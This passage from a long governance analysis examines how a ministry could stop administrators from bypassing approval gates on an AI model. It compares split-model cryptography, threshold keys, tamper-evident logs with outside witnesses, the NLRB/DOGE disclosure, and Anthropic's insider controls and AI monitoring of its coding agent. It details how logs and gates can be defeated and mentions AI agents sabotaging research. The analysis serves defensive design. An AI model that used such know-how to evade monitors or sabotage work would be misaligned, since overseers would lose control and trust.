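PUMA's design is the closest to the ministry's three hosts. If the model needed 200 tokens to plan the suspension of payments, PUMA would take about nine hours with a 7-billion-weight model. The projected times are almost four days with 70 billion weights and three weeks with 405 billion. These estimates exclude the time to read the command. *From Models to Services* (2026), a survey of ways to check hosted models, puts PUMA at about five minutes per token.

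SIGMA looks much faster, but its times leave out the preparation. For each query, the dealer must supply 255–419 gigabytes of fresh random data at the published model sizes, and about 1.4 terabytes at 70 billion weights, which would take some 20 minutes to move over a fast local network. Systems of this type hide each number by adding a random mask and then show the masked number to both servers. The dealer knows the masks, so a dealer who cooperates with one server can uncover everything. An engineer who administered both the dealer and one server could do this alone.

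*FuseFSS* (Ma, Li and Schmid, 2026) reports a speed-up of 1.24 to 1.5 times over SIGMA. This is useful progress, but private computation is still a thousand to a hundred thousand times slower than ordinary computation. Most of the overhead comes from the non-linear steps between the large multiplications, such as comparing a number with zero. *Optimizing Privacy-Preserving Primitives to Support LLM-Scale Applications* (2025) explains that these steps need heavier cryptography, whereas multiplying by weights adds fairly little overhead, as in the worked example. Adding hosts also slows the computation. In tests on very small networks, *Federated Inference* (2026) found that going from two parties to five raised the time for one answer from a fraction of a second to several seconds, even without network delays.

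The projections are somewhat uncertain because nobody has run these systems at such sizes. Das and colleagues found that the largest model anyone had run under full cryptographic protection had 13 billion weights, a record unchanged since 2024, while the largest public models had passed a trillion. They also found only one directly comparable pair of systems among 1,891, so the table can't show which method is best. But the order of magnitude stayed the same when they tried different assumptions about how overhead grows, so the conclusion that a large split model would be impractically slow seems safe for now.

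Many results in this field also don't serve the ministry's purposes, because they usually aim to hide a customer's request from the company that runs the model. *An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation for Privacy-Preserving Llama 3 8B Inference* (2026) computes on encrypted requests, but its server holds the weights unencrypted, so the server's administrator could run the model alone. Ma and colleagues treat the weights as public by default, although their method also works with split weights. *Maverick* (2026) handles a model with 400 billion weights at up to 33 tokens per second, but at that speed it only lets a user verify the answers and hides nothing. A ministry choosing among such systems should first check that no single host ever holds the complete weights.

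### Cheaper ways to split control

A simpler approach is to give each host some of the model's layers. Each host runs its layers and passes the result to the next, so any host can refuse to take part, and the model runs at nearly normal speed. Martic, Leike and colleagues (2018) proposed this in *Scaling shared model governance via model splitting* because cryptographic methods were too slow for training large networks. To test how hard it would be for someone with most of a model to rebuild the rest, they trained image classifiers and game-playing programs, erased part of each, and measured the computation needed to retrain it as a share of the computation used in the original training.

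How hard a network was to complete depended less on how many weights were missing than on their type and position. Networks with shortcuts that carry data around a layer were easier to complete. Language models use such shortcuts, which is a bad sign for the ministry. Martic and colleagues gave their attacker all the original training data, which the ministry's administrators might not have, but they also warned that much faster retraining methods probably exist. Das and colleagues report that recent attacks on splitting schemes without cryptography have recovered hidden weights in one case and users' inputs in another. Splitting by layers would delay a dishonest administrator but might not stop one.

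The ministry could instead leave the model whole and split a key, as Vault does when it starts. By default, Vault divides the key that opens its storage into five shares, any three of which will open it. That resembles the ministry's quorum, but HashiCorp explains that the shares are used only to open the storage, and ordinary access rules apply afterward. Once three people have opened it, someone with root on the machine can read the key from memory.

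In a better design, each of the three hosts keeps one share of a signing key, and the hosts never combine their shares. Each host checks the approvers' signatures itself and contributes its part of a joint signature on the exact instruction. The payment system acts only on instructions that carry the complete signature. Producing a signature takes far less computation than running a model, so the delay is small. If the payment system can check the approvers' signatures directly, that is simpler and needs no extra hosts. Splitting a key suits an older system that can check only one signature.

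Like any check at the payment system, this one does not stop an administrator from using a copied model for other work. That may be acceptable to a ministry mainly worried about unauthorized payments, but it would be a serious gap if the model could do harm by giving advice alone.

### One domain, several domains and added hardware

Software alone cannot protect a gate inside one administrative domain from its administrator, because whoever controls the lowest layer can copy, alter and restore everything above it. It can resist someone with less control, such as a person who has root but not the startup settings, or who controls one virtual machine but not the host. If obfuscation became practical, it might keep the weights hidden and the signature check intact, but it would not stop an administrator from reusing an old approval. Within one domain, the ministry's remaining protection is that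 somebody outside might find out afterwards.

When a secret is split across several domains, ordinary software can resist any group of administrators too small to recover it. Today this is practical for keys and small models, but not for the large models that would be most useful to the ministry. Someone trustworthy must also split the secret and destroy the original. The domains must be separate in practice. Three hosts that install updates from the same deployment pipeline belong to one domain, because whoever controls the pipeline can collect all the shares, and the same is true of three virtual machines in one cloud account. The hosts' administrators also need to answer to different people, for the same reason as under a two-person rule.

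*Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) uses "shared model governance" to mean that a model runs only if all the parties agree, and lists protected hardware as another way to achieve this. For large models, the practical alternative is confidential-computing hardware, which hides a running program's memory from the machine's owner. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) cites benchmarks in which such hardware slowed computation by less than 7%. If the chip works as intended, it can stop an administrator who has only root access from reading the weights. The ministry would then depend on the chip's maker and on whoever decides which program the chip will accept.

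A small trial suggests how separate organisations might share that decision. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (2025) describes a test that the UK's AI Safety Institute and the AI company Anthropic ran inside protected hardware, where neither could see the other's material. The run took less than two hours. It used public test questions and GPT-2, a small model that anyone can download, so neither side risked losing anything important if the protection failed.

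## Logs an administrator cannot quietly rewrite

If the ministry can't stop an administrator from bypassing the gate, it can still try to make sure that somebody finds out. Others can then reverse some of the harm and punish whoever caused it, and the risk of exposure may deter other administrators. Detection depends on logs, which root can edit like any other file. Even a rule that two people must approve deleting audit records works only while the software that enforces it is intact. Cryptography can make the edits evident to someone outside, though it can't prevent them.

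### A chain of hashes

In a hash-chained log, each entry comes with a hash computed from its own text and the previous entry's hash. Write Dⱼ for the text of entry j and Yⱼ for its chain value:

> Yⱼ = H(Yⱼ₋₁, Dⱼ)

Suppose a log records that the model suspended payments to accounts 5, 8 and 2, in that order. A toy hash multiplies the previous chain value by 7, adds the account number, and keeps the last two digits. Starting from 0, the chain values are 5, 43 and 3, since 7 × 43 + 2 = 303. If an administrator later changes account 8 to account 1, the values become 5, 36 and 54. An auditor who wrote down the original final value, 3, can tell that someone has changed the log, even without a copy of the original entries.

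With this toy hash, the administrator could get back to 3 by also changing the last account number to 51. A real hash function makes that infeasible.

Because the chain's formula is public, an administrator with root can edit an entry and recompute every later value, and the log will look consistent again. The chain protects the log only if a copy of the final value is kept where the administrator can't reach it.

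### Replacing and erasing keys

Schneier and Kelsey, in *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines*, consider a machine that an attacker might take over between its contacts with a trusted machine elsewhere. For the ministry, these could be the gate's machine and a server at the national audit office. The two machines begin by sharing a secret key, A₀. For each new entry, the gate's machine computes the chain value and then uses the current key to compute a tag, Zⱼ, which nobody can produce without that key. It then hashes the key to get the next one and erases the old one:

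> Zⱼ = MAC(Aⱼ, Yⱼ), then Aⱼ₊₁ = H(Aⱼ), then erase Aⱼ

Because nobody can run the hash backwards, an intruder who takes over after entry 100 and finds only the key for entry 101 can't compute a valid tag for an altered version of any earlier entry. They can delete the last ten entries, but they can't write replacements or add a valid closing entry to make the log appear to end there. The audit office can recompute every key from A₀, so it will notice the gap at the next contact. The design also encrypts each entry with a key derived from Aⱼ, so the intruder can't read what the machine recorded before the break-in.

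Cryptographers call this property forward security. Bellare and Yee developed it for audit logs in *Forward-Security in Private-Key Cryptography* (2001, first version 1998), so that after a break-in nobody could insert, alter, delete or reorder earlier entries without detection.

Both designs work well against an intruder who gains access at a particular moment, but the ministry's administrator has had root from the start. Forward security protects only the entries written before the administrator first copied a key. An administrator who saved A₀ on the first day could rewrite the whole log years later. Schneier and Kelsey also assume that the machine can erase old keys beyond recovery, but a routine snapshot of a virtual machine's memory might preserve them. The technique therefore works best against an administrator who turns dishonest without having planned to.

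Schneier and Kelsey point out that a machine with a fast, reliable connection to the trusted machine can avoid the problem by sending each entry there immediately. The ministry should do this, and use forward-secure keys to cover periods when the connection is down.

Neither measure protects log entries made after a takeover, when the machine will record "whatever the attacker wants it to write" or nothing at all. A careful attacker could log a fake break-in hours after the real one, so that investigators search the wrong period.

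### Witnesses outside the ministry

With a shared key, anyone who can check the log can also forge it. If a ministry and an audit office sharing a key produced different versions of the log, a court couldn't tell which of them had cheated. Holt and Seamons (2005), in *Logcrypt*, used public-key cryptography so that outsiders can verify entries but not create them. *Efficient, Compromise Resilient and Append-Only Cryptographic Schemes* (2012) describes a method in which each verifier stores only one small key, however many entries or logging machines there are.

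Even with public checking, the ministry could keep two valid logs and show one to the audit office and the other to the court. Outside witnesses can prevent this. Every few minutes, the ministry sends them its latest chain value. Each witness checks that the new log extends the version it last saw, signs the value, and keeps a copy. Web browsers already rely on public append-only logs to expose improperly issued website certificates.

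Suppose a log is valid only if four of five witnesses have signed it. Two conflicting versions would need eight signatures from five witnesses, so at least three witnesses must have signed both. The ministry would have to corrupt three outside bodies to rewrite its log unnoticed. The witnesses can sign a hash of the log without reading the commands, because any change to the text would change the hash.

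Schneier and Kelsey suggest that logging machines could also witness each other's logs by recording their chain values. If the ministry did this with five machines in its own cluster, a cluster-admin could rewrite all five logs to match. The witnesses must therefore be in other administrative domains and be controlled by people the minister can't dismiss.

Witnesses can also help when an administrator would prefer not to log a command. A separately administered payment system could refuse any instruction on the short list that arrives without the witnesses' signatures on its log entry. An administrator who left the instruction out of the log then couldn't get the payment system to carry it out.

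### Matching the model's work to approvals

A witnessed log proves that nobody has changed the records the ministry submitted, but not that the ministry submitted all of them. A command that an administrator sends straight to the inference server never reaches the gate's log. To find it, auditors have to compare the gate's log with records kept elsewhere.

Auditors would need the list of approvals, the records of the model's work (its requests and computing time), and the instructions other systems received from it. An instruction with no matching approval suggests that someone bypassed the gate. If a command was approved but no system received it, it may have failed, or someone may be holding it back for later. Routine requests need no approval, so the auditors would also need the gate's log of those requests, and should read a sample in case someone has disguised a restricted command as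 a routine one.

Comparing outputs is more precise than comparing computing time, because each suspended payment is a separate event and a single unmatched one is enough to start an inquiry. Suppose the inference servers run for 1,000 hours a week, and auditors can predict this from the logged requests to within 2%. Up to 20 hours of secret use could go unnoticed, and a ten-second command certainly would. But an administrator who spent 100 hours a week using the model to profile a minister's opponents would stand out. Computing time might be the only trace of this, because profiling sends no instructions to the payment system. If the administrator ran a stolen copy of the model elsewhere, the ministry's computing records would contain no trace either.

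Someone who can edit both the approvals and the payment records can make them agree, so the comparison depends on independent sources. It would be better if the bank sent its payment records directly to the audit office and the cloud provider did the same with its bills.

### The National Labor Relations Board disclosure

A cloud bill was one of the clues in a disputed case at the US National Labor Relations Board (NLRB), which handles complaints about unfair labour practices. In Whistleblower Aid's *Disclosure of Cyber Security Breach and Data Exfiltration through DOGE Systems* (2025), Daniel Berulis, who worked on the agency's cloud systems, gives a sworn declaration about staff of the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), President Trump's cost-cutting initiative.

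Berulis declared that on 3 March 2025 an assistant chief information officer passed on an instruction to keep no logs or records of the accounts created for DOGE staff. These were to be "tenant owner" accounts, which could read, copy and alter almost anything, including logs, and had more power than the chief information officer's own account. Berulis himself had to give a reason and get approval whenever he needed privileged access, and his highest role lasted at most an hour. The agency had auditor roles that could read systems without changing them, but he said that using those instead "was not open to discussion".

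Over the following days, he found missing records, disabled monitoring tools and weakened sign-in rules. About 10 gigabytes appeared to have left the case management system, and outgoing network traffic had spiked. The agency's cloud bill had risen by 8% in a month, although the report listed no new resources. He thought someone might have created something expensive and quickly removed it.

The declaration is detailed, but Berulis heard about the logging instruction second-hand. He also acknowledged that he couldn't prove what data had left or tell which accounts DOGE staff had used, partly because of the missing logs. He said DOGE accounts had downloaded certain programs, and Krebs on Security (2025) found that one of them closely resembled a program a DOGE employee had published that January. The resemblance is weak evidence of who downloaded it, since the code came from a public website.

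The agency's spokesman denied the allegations, telling NPR (2025) that DOGE had neither requested nor received access to its systems and that an internal investigation had "determined that no breach of agency systems occurred". A White House spokeswoman said that DOGE's team had been "extremely public and transparent" in its work, including at the NLRB, but her published statement did not address the specific claims.

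By May 2025, the agency's inspector general had opened an investigation, according to FedScoop's *National Labor Relations Board watchdog investigating DOGE, potential data breach*. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, limited its review to 16 April through 25 July 2025 to avoid overlapping with that investigation. GAO's *Department of Government Efficiency* (2026) found no sign-ins during that period by the two DOGE staff assigned to the agency. They had requested access to seven personnel systems but never collected their laptops. Agency officials told GAO that DOGE first contacted them on 15 April, which conflicts with Berulis's account of a visit in early March.

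The agency deleted the pair's accounts on individual systems in August 2025, before GAO asked to see them, so GAO couldn't verify what those accounts had permission to do. A WIRED article excerpted in beSpacific's *Federal Investigators Say Certain DOGE Records Were Deleted* (2026) concluded that the records of what DOGE staff had accessed were gone. That conclusion goes further than GAO's findings, because GAO still had the sign-in logs for the pair's main accounts. The deleted accounts were also created after Berulis's disclosure, so they can't be used to establish what happened in March. The same article reported that the inspector general's investigation was still open in July 2026.

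More than a year later, nobody has publicly established what happened in March 2025. If an outside body had held a live copy of the access logs, it could probably have confirmed much of Berulis's account or cleared the people he accused. Honest administrators therefore also have a reason to want one.

### Detection time and time to harm

Detection prevents harm only if someone able to act learns of the misuse in time. Write T_d for the time until that person learns of it, T_r for the time they need to stop it, and T_h for the time until the harm is irreversible. Detection prevents the harm if

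> T_d + T_r < T_h.

By Berulis's account, he noticed something odd a day after the call about the accounts and told the chief information officer three days later. In the fourth week, the agency's head of security decided to report the matter to the federal team that responds to cyber incidents, but in early April instructions came to drop the report. Congress received the disclosure on 14 April, six weeks after the call. Any stolen data would have left the agency long before then. If his account is accurate, better logs would have given Berulis stronger evidence, but most of the delay came after he had noticed the problem.

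Reporting can also be risky. Whistleblower Aid said that someone taped a threatening note to Berulis's door while he was preparing the disclosure, but that it did not know who had done so. The people who receive a report may also depend on the organisation they oversee. According to the NLRB Office of Inspector General's *Semiannual Report* (2026), the agency accepted a $600,000 cut to the office's budget, for which the inspector general had requested $2.3 million. She warned that she would not be able to maintain sufficient oversight. The agency had also not yet carried out her office's 2025 recommendations to review all privileged accounts every year and meet federal logging requirements, although an audit that year rated the NLRB's security programme "effective" overall.

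The times in the table are rough guesses, but the range matters more than the exact figures.

| Misuse of the ministry's model | Time until the harm is hard to reverse | What might reveal it | What detection can achieve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diverting a small payment every day | Months | A monthly comparison of payments with approvals | It prevents most of the loss |
| Profiling a minister's opponents | Weeks | Unexplained computing time | It ends the profiling, but the minister keeps what he has learned |
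| Suspending a region's payments | Days | An unmatched instruction, or complaints from the region | It gets the payments restored, if someone can order this |
| Directing security forces during a seizure of power | Hours | Unmatched orders, or the events themselves | Very little, unless someone outside can block the orders at once |

An administrator can also time an action to delay its detection. If auditors compare the records every midnight, someone who acts at one in the morning has 23 hours before the next comparison. Comparing them every five minutes removes most of that delay, but somebody still has to read the alert, believe it and have the power to respond. During a seizure of power, the judges and legislators who should receive the alert may be under arrest.

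Schneier and Kelsey observe that many security systems don't prevent fraud but collect evidence of it, and rely on the courts to deter people from trying. That works for an administrator who steals money, because the courts will still be able to try the case. A leader who takes control of the state may also take control of the courts, and then no one can use the evidence to prosecute the leader. The evidence is more likely to deter the leader's accomplices. An engineer who thinks the attempt might fail has to consider that several outside bodies already hold a signed record of her part in it.

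The ministry's best chance of stopping a fast seizure of power is to catch the preparations. Altering the gate, copying the weights or testing a route around the gate may take days, and each step can leave a trace in a log that outsiders watch. But an administrator who already has a direct route to the model may leave few such traces and need no accomplices who could reveal the plan.

The ministry can also lengthen T_h by having the payment system hold each restricted instruction for a day and publish a notice, so that an outside body has time to object. Where a delay would do too much harm, the outside body could have a switch that automatically blocks any instruction with no matching approval. A false alarm could then stop legitimate payments, and the ministry would be giving an outside body the power to interrupt its work. These drawbacks are probably acceptable for payments. For orders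 to security forces in a real emergency, even a short interruption could lead to deaths, and a government may refuse to accept that risk.

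## Who holds administrator rights at AI developers and in government deployments

Who runs a ministry's model partly determines whether anyone outside the ministry could block an improper order. The ministry described so far administers its own gate and keeps the weights on machines it rents. A real government might instead send commands to a model that the developer runs. The developer's engineers would then hold root, cluster-admin and the other rights that can defeat a gate. Developers also use their strongest models internally, often before releasing them, so their controls matter even when no government is involved.

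### Two-party control at Anthropic

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has publicly described its controls on insiders since 2023. In *Frontier Model Security* (2023), it called two-party control necessary for all systems that develop, train, host or deploy frontier AI. Under two-party control, nobody has standing access to the critical systems, and a coworker must approve each request for temporary access. Anthropic said that it was still putting these controls in place, and that even a new AI lab without large resources could work this way. By October 2024, it planned to remove all persistent high-privilege access to model weights, according to a policy page from Anthropic (2026).

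In May 2025, Anthropic activated AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), a stronger set of protections, for Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model would significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), an employee who needs the model's weights must sign in with a physical security key, give a justification, and get a second person's authorization at the time of the request. The permission expires automatically. By February 2026, users of privileged cloud accounts also had to sign in again every hour, according to Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026).

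These rules are stricter than the US defence guidance on temporary access, which allows software to grant an administrator's request without a colleague's approval. They should stop one engineer from copying the weights through the normal access system. But the second person approves only the access, and whoever administers the access system may be able to get around the rules. In 2025, Anthropic listed reducing "exceptions and bypasses to our controls" among its remaining tasks, so there were some ways around them.

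Anthropic also limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold model weights. The weights take up several terabytes. At a hypothetical limit of one megabyte a second, copying two terabytes would take about 23 days, which would give the security team time to notice. Like the speed limit in Google's proxy, this limit does not stop a short command to the model.

### The exclusion of "sophisticated insiders"

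About a week before it activated ASL-3, Anthropic narrowed the security standard in version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, its voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks. The new version excluded "sophisticated insiders" from the people ASL-3 security had to stop. The previous version had explicitly excluded only highly sophisticated insiders whom a state had compromised.

Anthropic defines a sophisticated insider by access rather than skill, as someone who has persistent access to systems that process model weights or who can request temporary access. A basic insider has no such access and cannot request it. A new engineer who may request access therefore counts as sophisticated, even if a basic insider in the accounts department is a much better hacker. Everyone who can request the weights under two-party control is also a sophisticated insider. The control makes theft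 harder for them, but Anthropic does not claim that it is enough to stop them.

Anthropic gives its reasons in the changelog of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). For weapons, the danger was that large numbers of people would get a model without safeguards, which was more likely to happen through a jailbreak (a request phrased to get past the safeguards) than through theft. The few employees able to steal the weights made little difference to that risk. For automated AI research, the main danger was that the AI itself would sabotage the company's work, which could happen without anyone stealing the model.

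Outside critics objected that the exclusion might cover a large share of Anthropic's technical staff. They added that criminals often break in by taking over an employee's account, so a company that can't stop a sophisticated insider may also fail to stop a criminal group that has the insider's password. Anthropic still promised protection against such groups under ASL-3. Because of the timing, the critics suspected that the company could not meet the old standard. They acknowledged innocent explanations, such as temporary measures too costly to keep, and considered other developers' security commitments even weaker.

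The point about stolen accounts is the strongest of these, but two-party control partly addresses it, because a thief with one account still needs a second person's approval. Outsiders can't tell whether the suspicion about timing is justified without knowing which controls the company had that week.

Anthropic's reasoning fits the danger the company was considering, but not a seizure of power, for which a single unguarded copy of the model may be enough. Limiting the number of people who could take such a copy offers little protection if a leader can choose who those people are.

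### Whose staff count as insiders

Anthropic does not run all the machines that hold its weights. It sells access to its main models through the clouds of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which also build their own AI models. Under its ASL-3 standard, Anthropic promised protection against corporate espionage teams, and one critic argued that this had to include teams working for the cloud companies. A senior executive at a cloud company could send such a team to the machines that run Claude, and with unlimited physical access the team could probably extract the weights. The critic thought this unlikely to happen, but believed Anthropic had promised to prevent it and could not.

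A senior security official at Anthropic replied that the company extends ASL-3 protections to every cloud that hosts its models. A colleague said that version 2.2 had excluded the scenario, because it also counts people at a partner company with authorized access to the weights as insiders. The critic answered that hardly anyone would read "insiders" that way, and estimated that the category would contain 50 to 100 people if it covered only Anthropic's staff, and 2,000 to 3,000 if it covered everyone at the cloud companies who could reach the machines. The colleague thought the higher figure was wrong, since few people at partners had authorized access, and promised to argue for clearer wording.

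If 2% of people were corruptible, the invented rate used earlier, the smaller group would include one or two corruptible people and the larger group 40 to 60.

Some have defended the cloud companies' technology. Amazon designs its servers so that its own operators cannot sign in and read a customer's data, and an outside security firm found no gaps in that claim. This is good evidence that the design would stop a lone technician, but weaker evidence that it would stop an executive who can have it changed or a skilled team that has the hardware to itself for days.

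Anthropic's February 2026 definition has almost the same wording and still doesn't specify whose employees count. The company does require partners that host its ASL-3 models to have equivalent controls, including protection against insider threats. A ministry could avoid the ambiguity in its own rules by naming every organisation whose staff can access the machines, then deciding which of them it needs protection from.

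### Recommendations that reach the chief executive

In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote its policy as version 3.0, which separates what the company plans to do by itself from what it recommends for the whole industry. The recommendations go much further on insiders. Once AI systems can fully automate, or dramatically speed up, the work of large teams of top researchers, Anthropic recommends that a developer should be able to make a strong argument that even malicious insiders with the highest level of access could not use its models to cause a catastrophe. This would probably require controls that prevent staff, "up to and including the company's CEO", from getting around the company's internal usage rules.

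Anthropic's own plan for the same threshold contains no such control on its chief executive. The company would research stronger security, keep complete logs of critical development work, and use AI to search those logs for worrying behaviour by insiders. It says it can't commit to following the industry recommendations unilaterally. Its published notes on versions 3.2 and 3.3, from April and May 2026, list no change to this.

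In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) correctly says that Anthropic recommends protection against insiders as senior as the chief executive. His claim that security must now protect against insider threats overstates what Anthropic itself does, because its Risk Report from the same month still leaves sophisticated insiders outside the scope of ASL-3.

The company has changed its reason for leaving these insiders out. In 2025, it said the risks did not warrant protection against them. In 2026, it said such protection "requires security investments beyond what we've currently achieved". The newer explanation is more candid, and it should worry a government customer more, because the company is acknowledging a limit on what it can do.

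More broadly, Mowshowitz complains that Anthropic decides whether its own arguments are strong enough. This matters most for controls on its leaders, because the chief executive would help judge whether those controls were good enough. Under version 3.1, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, decide whether a risk assessment is adequate. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose the board, have to approve it only if the company relies heavily on the argument that its models add little to the danger from other companies' models.

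Some of the policy's other provisions make it harder for a leader to hide a bad decision, though none of them can block a command to a model. Most staff can read the full risk reports, and anyone on the staff can report a breach anonymously to more than one recipient. Since version 3.2, the Trust has been able to request an outside review of a risk report, and it must approve the reviewers.

### Watching everyone who works on the model

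In its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of public goals, Anthropic (2026) aims to move toward "eyes on everything" by January 2027. The company would keep central records of all critical AI development and use AI to search them for concerning behaviour by people or AI systems.

In February 2026, an AI supervisor at Anthropic checked at least 10% of the actions that Claude Code, the company's coding agent, took for more than 90% of employees. It raised about 10,000 alerts a week. A second model removed common false alarms, a third summarised the rest, and a researcher then read the summaries and about 20 full transcripts. In one test, the supervisor caught 91% of 187 simulated attacks.

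Those attacks imitated a misbehaving AI agent, so the result provides little evidence about a dishonest administrator who types commands without the agent. A small minority of employees had also opted out, some because they handled users' private data. Anthropic separately monitors its servers and devices for malicious insiders, but it published no comparable test of that monitoring.

The company also found that employees were poor at reviewing the agent's commands. They missed even simple disguises, probably because nearly every command they saw was harmless. A colleague who approves dozens of routine access requests could easily become just as careless, which would weaken two-party control even if everyone followed the rules.

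Another project checks that the model's answers come from a particular set of weights. A prototype runs on live traffic, and related work on signing that traffic has caught one rare, harmless fault. Such a check could show a ministry that an administrator had secretly replaced the model. But neither this check nor a fingerprint of the weights would reveal an unapproved command to the correct model.

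In October 2026, Anthropic added security goals for data centres because it is building its own. Running its own machines would remove cloud companies' staff as possible insiders, but it would also remove an outside company that might notice or refuse an improper order. Anthropic has separately committed to bringing in independent evaluators with unusually deep access to its models and internal information. They could be useful witnesses, especially if they receive log copies that executives can't alter.

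### The SL5 draft standard

In 2024, RAND, an American research institute, set out five security levels for model weights. The first should stop amateurs, and the third should stop cybercrime groups and some insiders. The fourth should withstand ordinary operations by the most capable state agencies, and the fifth their top-priority operations. Anthropic recommends that the industry meet roughly the fourth level once AI can automate research.

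*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) drafts requirements for the fifth level, which assumes an opponent comparable to 1,000 experts working for years with a budget of up to $1 billion. The draft builds on the NIST catalogue that contains the dual-authorization entries and focuses on measures that take years to prepare. Its contributors include OpenAI's head of security, a deputy head of security at Anthropic, and a former head of security at Google DeepMind. They took part as individuals and did not necessarily endorse the whole draft, so their involvement is not evidence that any of these companies will adopt it.

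The protected network has no connection to outside networks. Inside it, the weights stay in "weight enclaves", isolated groups of machines that run minimal software. All code must pass tests and be signed before it runs there. Read strictly, this rules out interactive coding, in which a researcher runs a few lines of code on the model, then revises them and tries again. Much research on models works this way. A physical limit on outgoing data should prevent anyone from removing the weights over the network even if the other defences fail.

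The draft sorts staff into five levels by access. People at the top levels have interviews, as do those who vouch for them. Monitoring intensifies with each level, and the people with custody of the most sensitive assets must follow special rules and accept restrictions after they leave. Two people must authorize critical operations on protected models. Only staff at the highest level may enter the most secure areas without an escort, and even they can't be there alone.

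The draft also calls for a form of confidential computing in which AI chips block the host computer from reading their memory. Thiergart and colleagues note that current chips fall short of this. Nvidia's Blackwell chips, for example, rely on a protected area of the host's main processor for part of this isolation, and makers of commercial chips don't claim that their products withstand physical attacks. Current designs also can't prevent someone from combining several permitted operations to leak data.

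Together, these measures would close most of the routes that an administrator of the ministry's gate could use alone. But signing a program does not make it check approvals, so the ministry would also have to build the check on its approvers' signatures into the signed program. An administrator could then remove the check only by having a new version tested, authorized and signed.

The timetable is also a problem. The draft aims to let developers reach the fifth level by 2028 or 2029, but Anthropic considers it plausible that its systems could automate the work of top research teams as soon as early 2027.

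### Orders from the company's own leaders

Thiergart and colleagues treat insiders as a threat, and their dual-authorization rules apply whatever the insider's motive. But they designed the standard mainly to stop foreign states and thieves from taking or sabotaging a company's models, and a chief executive who wants to misuse a model doesn't need to steal it.

Suppose the chief executive of a company that meets the standard orders a new inference program that omits the signature check. Engineers write and test it, two authorized people approve it, and the company signs it. Every control has worked as intended, and the log records a properly authorized change. As with a minister's administrators, involving several people makes the order more likely to be exposed, but the executive may be able to dismiss all of them.

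The company also makes the main decisions under the standard. It chooses which models to protect and vets its own staff. Its chief security officer or site security manager certifies the secure facilities, whereas government officials do this under the rules the draft adapts. Vetting is probably better at finding people with suspicious connections than at finding people who would obey a bad order.

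Thiergart and colleagues ask whether private vetting can be good enough at this level, or whether the government must help. Government vetting would probably catch more spies, but it would also give the government some power over who may work on the model. That is a serious drawback if the government's leader is the one planning to misuse the model.

The same measures would be more useful against a company's own leaders if an outside body certified the facilities and every new program for the weight enclave needed that body's signature as well as the company's. The leaders would then need an accomplice they could not fire. However, the outside body would have to keep the model's secrets as carefully as the company does.

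### Claude on classified networks

Claude Gov, Anthropic's group of models for the US government, is an example of how the rights can be divided in practice. These Claude models have extra training for national security work, which among other things makes them refuse fewer requests in that field. Users reach them through Amazon's Secret and Top Secret clouds, and must hold at least a Secret clearance and work from an accredited network. In February 2026, the most capable Claude Gov model was based on Claude Sonnet 4.5. It behaved roughly like the ordinary version in tests, but Anthropic described the alignment of the other Claude Gov models, meaning how well their goals match what their makers intended, as unknown.

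Anthropic also states that it does not currently monitor how people use these models. Secrecy is a likely reason, because records of classified work can't simply leave the network. In 2025, Anthropic had described later checks on usage in every environment that hosted its ASL-3 models. The two statements may cover different models and so may not conflict, but a government customer should not assume that the developer's usual monitoring comes with the model.

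Requiring a clearance keeps out people without one but does little to restrict senior officials, who normally have one. If such an official misused Claude Gov, Anthropic would probably hear of it from someone else, if at all. The model's tendency to refuse is the safeguard most likely to remain in place without the company's attention, but the extra training deliberately reduces that tendency for some requests.

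Even on a government network, control of a model can be divided among several parties. The developer trains each new version, the cloud company runs the machines, and the customer may control the account, the system prompt and any filters. Somebody has to decide who may install a new version, change the instructions or switch the model off, and the contract is the natural place to do so. Anthropic's policy requires its Responsible Scaling Officer to review major contracts, but only for consistency with that policy.

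### Gates run by the vendor or by the customer

The developer administers a vendor-run gate and the model behind it, while the ministry administers both when the gate is customer-run. The approvers could be the same five officials with the same keys in either case, but the two arrangements differ in whose administrators can defeat the gate and who can stop them.

| Arrangement | Whose administrators can defeat the gate | Who could stop the ministry's leader | Who could stop the developer's leader |
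|---|---|---|---|
| The developer runs the gate and the model | The developer's, and those of any cloud company it uses | The developer, if it notices and refuses | The ministry, if its payment system checks approvals itself |
| The ministry runs both on its own machines | The ministry's | The ministry's own staff, or an outside body with power to intervene | The ministry, except for anything hidden in the weights before delivery |
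| A cloud company hosts both for the ministry | The cloud company's, and whoever owns the ministry's account | The cloud company, if the law and the contract allow it | The ministry or the cloud company, with the same exception |
| The developer uses its own model internally | The developer's | Does not apply | The developer's staff, its board, or an outside body with power to intervene |
| The ministry and the developer each run a gate, and both must accept a command | Neither side's alone | The developer | The ministry |

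A vendor-run gate gives better protection against a minister, who can't order the developer's engineers to change it and can't promote or dismiss them. The government might still threaten to cancel contracts or pass a law that compels the company to cooperate, but this takes time and is likely to attract attention. The protection also depends on the developer noticing misuse. If the developer doesn't monitor usage, the ministry's administrators have almost as much freedom as if they ran the model themselves.

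The same arrangement exposes the ministry to the developer. A single engineer at the developer might be able to change the model's system prompt, as someone did with Grok's, or order it to suspend payments. Forethought's list of likely coup leaders also includes the heads of AI projects. The ministry's best defence is a payment system that checks the approvers' signatures and that the developer can't administer.

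A customer-run gate removes most of this exposure but brings back the ministry's original problem with its own administrators. The developer can no longer monitor the model and can do little beyond withholding the next version. Withholding it matters only if the ministry needs it soon, and a leader who is trying to seize power may not.

Two gates are the most promising arrangement. The developer's inference server would check the approvers' signatures against its own copy of the key table, and the ministry's payment system would check them again. If one administrator on each side could defeat that side's check, it would take both of them to get an unapproved payment order through, and they would answer to different leaders. The developer would have to keep its gate on machines that the ministry can't administer, so the arrangement would not work if the ministry also held a copy of the weights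 and mainly feared uses that never reach the payment system.

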